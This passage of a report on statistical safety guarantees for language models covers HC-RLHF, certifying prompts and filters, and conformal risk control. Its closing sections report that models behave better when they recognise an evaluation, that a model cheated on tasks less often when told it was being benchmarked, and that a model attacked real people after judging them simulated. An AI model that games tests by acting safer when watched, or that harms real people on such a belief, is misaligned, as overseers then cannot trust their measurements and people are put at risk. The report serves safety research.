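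*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the scoring itself by training a model against the worst scoring rule within a chosen distance of the original. In principle, this protects against moderate errors in a harm model. However, the user has to choose the distance without knowing how wrong the harm model is, just as a user who expects distribution shift has to guess its size. The theorems guarantee that training converges, but they don't guarantee that harm stays below a limit. The experiments, which included a safety task for a language model, were meant to check convergence.

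SafeDPO, a 2025 method, has the same goal as Safe RLHF but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which trains a model directly on examples. It could simplify candidate selection. Like the other changes to training, it works with any safety test.

### What becomes expensive as models grow

The safety test uses only a model's responses, so the number of prompts it needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For a given amount of variation in the harm scores, 4,000 prompts give the same margin for a model with 3 billion parameters as for one a thousand times larger. Each response from the larger model takes more compute, but 4,000 responses take very little compared with training.

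Refusals are more expensive with large language models. If HC-RLHF refuses, the developer has already paid for the training run, whereas a patient whose insulin algorithm refuses keeps the current settings for another month. This is a good reason for HC-RLHF's large training margin, even though the margin may make the model somewhat less helpful.

A developer can also prepare for refusals by saving copies of the model at several points during training and testing all of them. With five copies and δ at 0.1, each test gets a tolerance of 0.02. This widens the t-test margin by about 60 percent, but with 4,000 prompts the margin is still only 0.03 standard deviations. If the final model fails, an earlier copy may pass, so the developer may not have to start again.

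The guarantee applies to each version separately, so a developer who trains and tests a new version every week with δ at 0.1 could release about five violating versions a year on average without breaking it.

The time and computation needed for testing also depend on what the model does. HC-RLHF scores single responses, which take seconds to produce. For an agent that works through many steps on its own, each test case is a whole task, and the harm model must be able to score everything the agent did. Running 4,000 such tasks would take far more time and computation than generating 4,000 chat responses, and some harms would appear only if the test environment made them possible.

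Nobody appears to have published a trial of HC-RLHF on a model with more than 3 billion parameters. Neither the original paper nor the work on RAD reports any use of the method in a product.

### Certifying a prompt, a filter or a blend

A developer can avoid expensive refusals by training the model first and then certifying something that is cheaper to change. Learn Then Test works for any list of settings, including different versions of the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Suppose a developer has ten versions and wants at most 1 percent of responses to be harmful, with δ at 0.05. On 4,000 test prompts, a single version chosen in advance would pass with up to 29 harmful responses. Dividing δ among ten versions lowers the limit to 24 for each. The developer can use the most helpful version that passes. If none passes, the developer has paid for 40,000 responses but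 hasn't wasted a training run.

Filters work in a similar way. A second model scores each response, and the system withholds any that score above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff never lets more harmful responses through, so fixed-order testing and conformal risk control are both suitable. The test needs a separate way of identifying harm, such as human reviewers, because a filter judged by its own scores would always pass. A cutoff can also be safe because it withholds nearly everything, so a developer should report how many harmless responses still get through.

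For some limits, being more cautious can increase the measured harm. Suppose a filter removes doubtful claims from answers to medical questions, and the user limits the share of the remaining claims that are false. An answer with three true claims and one false one is 25 percent false. If a stricter cutoff removes two of the true claims, the share rises to 50 percent. Standard conformal risk control doesn't cover this case. Prinster and colleagues extended it by starting from the most cautious setting and stopping before the first one that looks too risky. In their test on medical questions, the extended method controlled the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods and kept more of the true ones. Its guarantee also assumes, roughly, that replacing one record wouldn't change the result much.

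Their method for blending a new model with a known safe one doesn't require retraining either. It generates responses and rejects some at random, so that no response is more than a certain number of times as likely as under the safe model. Records from the safe model determine how high this cap can be. A developer can change the risk limit later without changing either model, though rejecting responses takes extra computation.

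Long responses could make a blend less useful. If a new model makes each word of a 200-word response 5 percent more likely than the safe model does, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A cap low enough to certify might exclude most of what the new model has learned. The method also requires an existing safe model, which a developer may not have for a new kind of task.

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates a response. A developer who wants a Seldonian guarantee could treat different balances as candidates and test them the same way as the ten sets of instructions.

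### When a model recognizes the test

Certifying a prompt or a filter still assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. A capable language model can sometimes distinguish the two, unlike a line fitted to résumés. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often state that they are in an evaluation and speculate about its purpose.

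The proof behind the safety test assumes the test responses are a sample of what the model will do after release. If the model acts differently when it recognizes a test, the confidence bound applies only to its behavior in tests. Adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the bound, but the bound still doesn't apply to the model's behavior after release.

A model that recognizes a test may behave no differently, or may look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions. If a model does worse in tests than in use, a Seldonian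 algorithm will too often refuse to return a solution, which is wasteful but not unsafe.

A model that behaves better in tests than in use is dangerous, and there is early evidence that this can happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Suppose a user forbids any model that cheats in more than 10 percent of runs. In a test of 1,000 runs with the line, Fable 5.2 would cheat about 70 times and pass, even though without the line it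 would cheat more than three times as often as the limit allows.

The experiment covered one environment, which peralice chose because an earlier test had shown the most telling change there, so the size of the gap may not be typical. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses a broader audit, in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a developer can't correct a confidence bound for the effect.

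Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation wasn't real. For a safety test, this means counting such cases as harms instead of excluding them.

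Part of the remedy is already in the Seldonian framework, which requires test cases to come from the same population as real ones. If the held-out prompts are a random sample of real conversations and reach the model in exactly the same form, the model cannot distinguish them from real use. This is feasible for chat but much harder for agents, because letting an untested agent repeat real tasks could do real damage, while a simulation may contain clues that it is one. Developers can instead measure harm on a small share of real tasks after release, but that depends on detecting what an agent has done. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.
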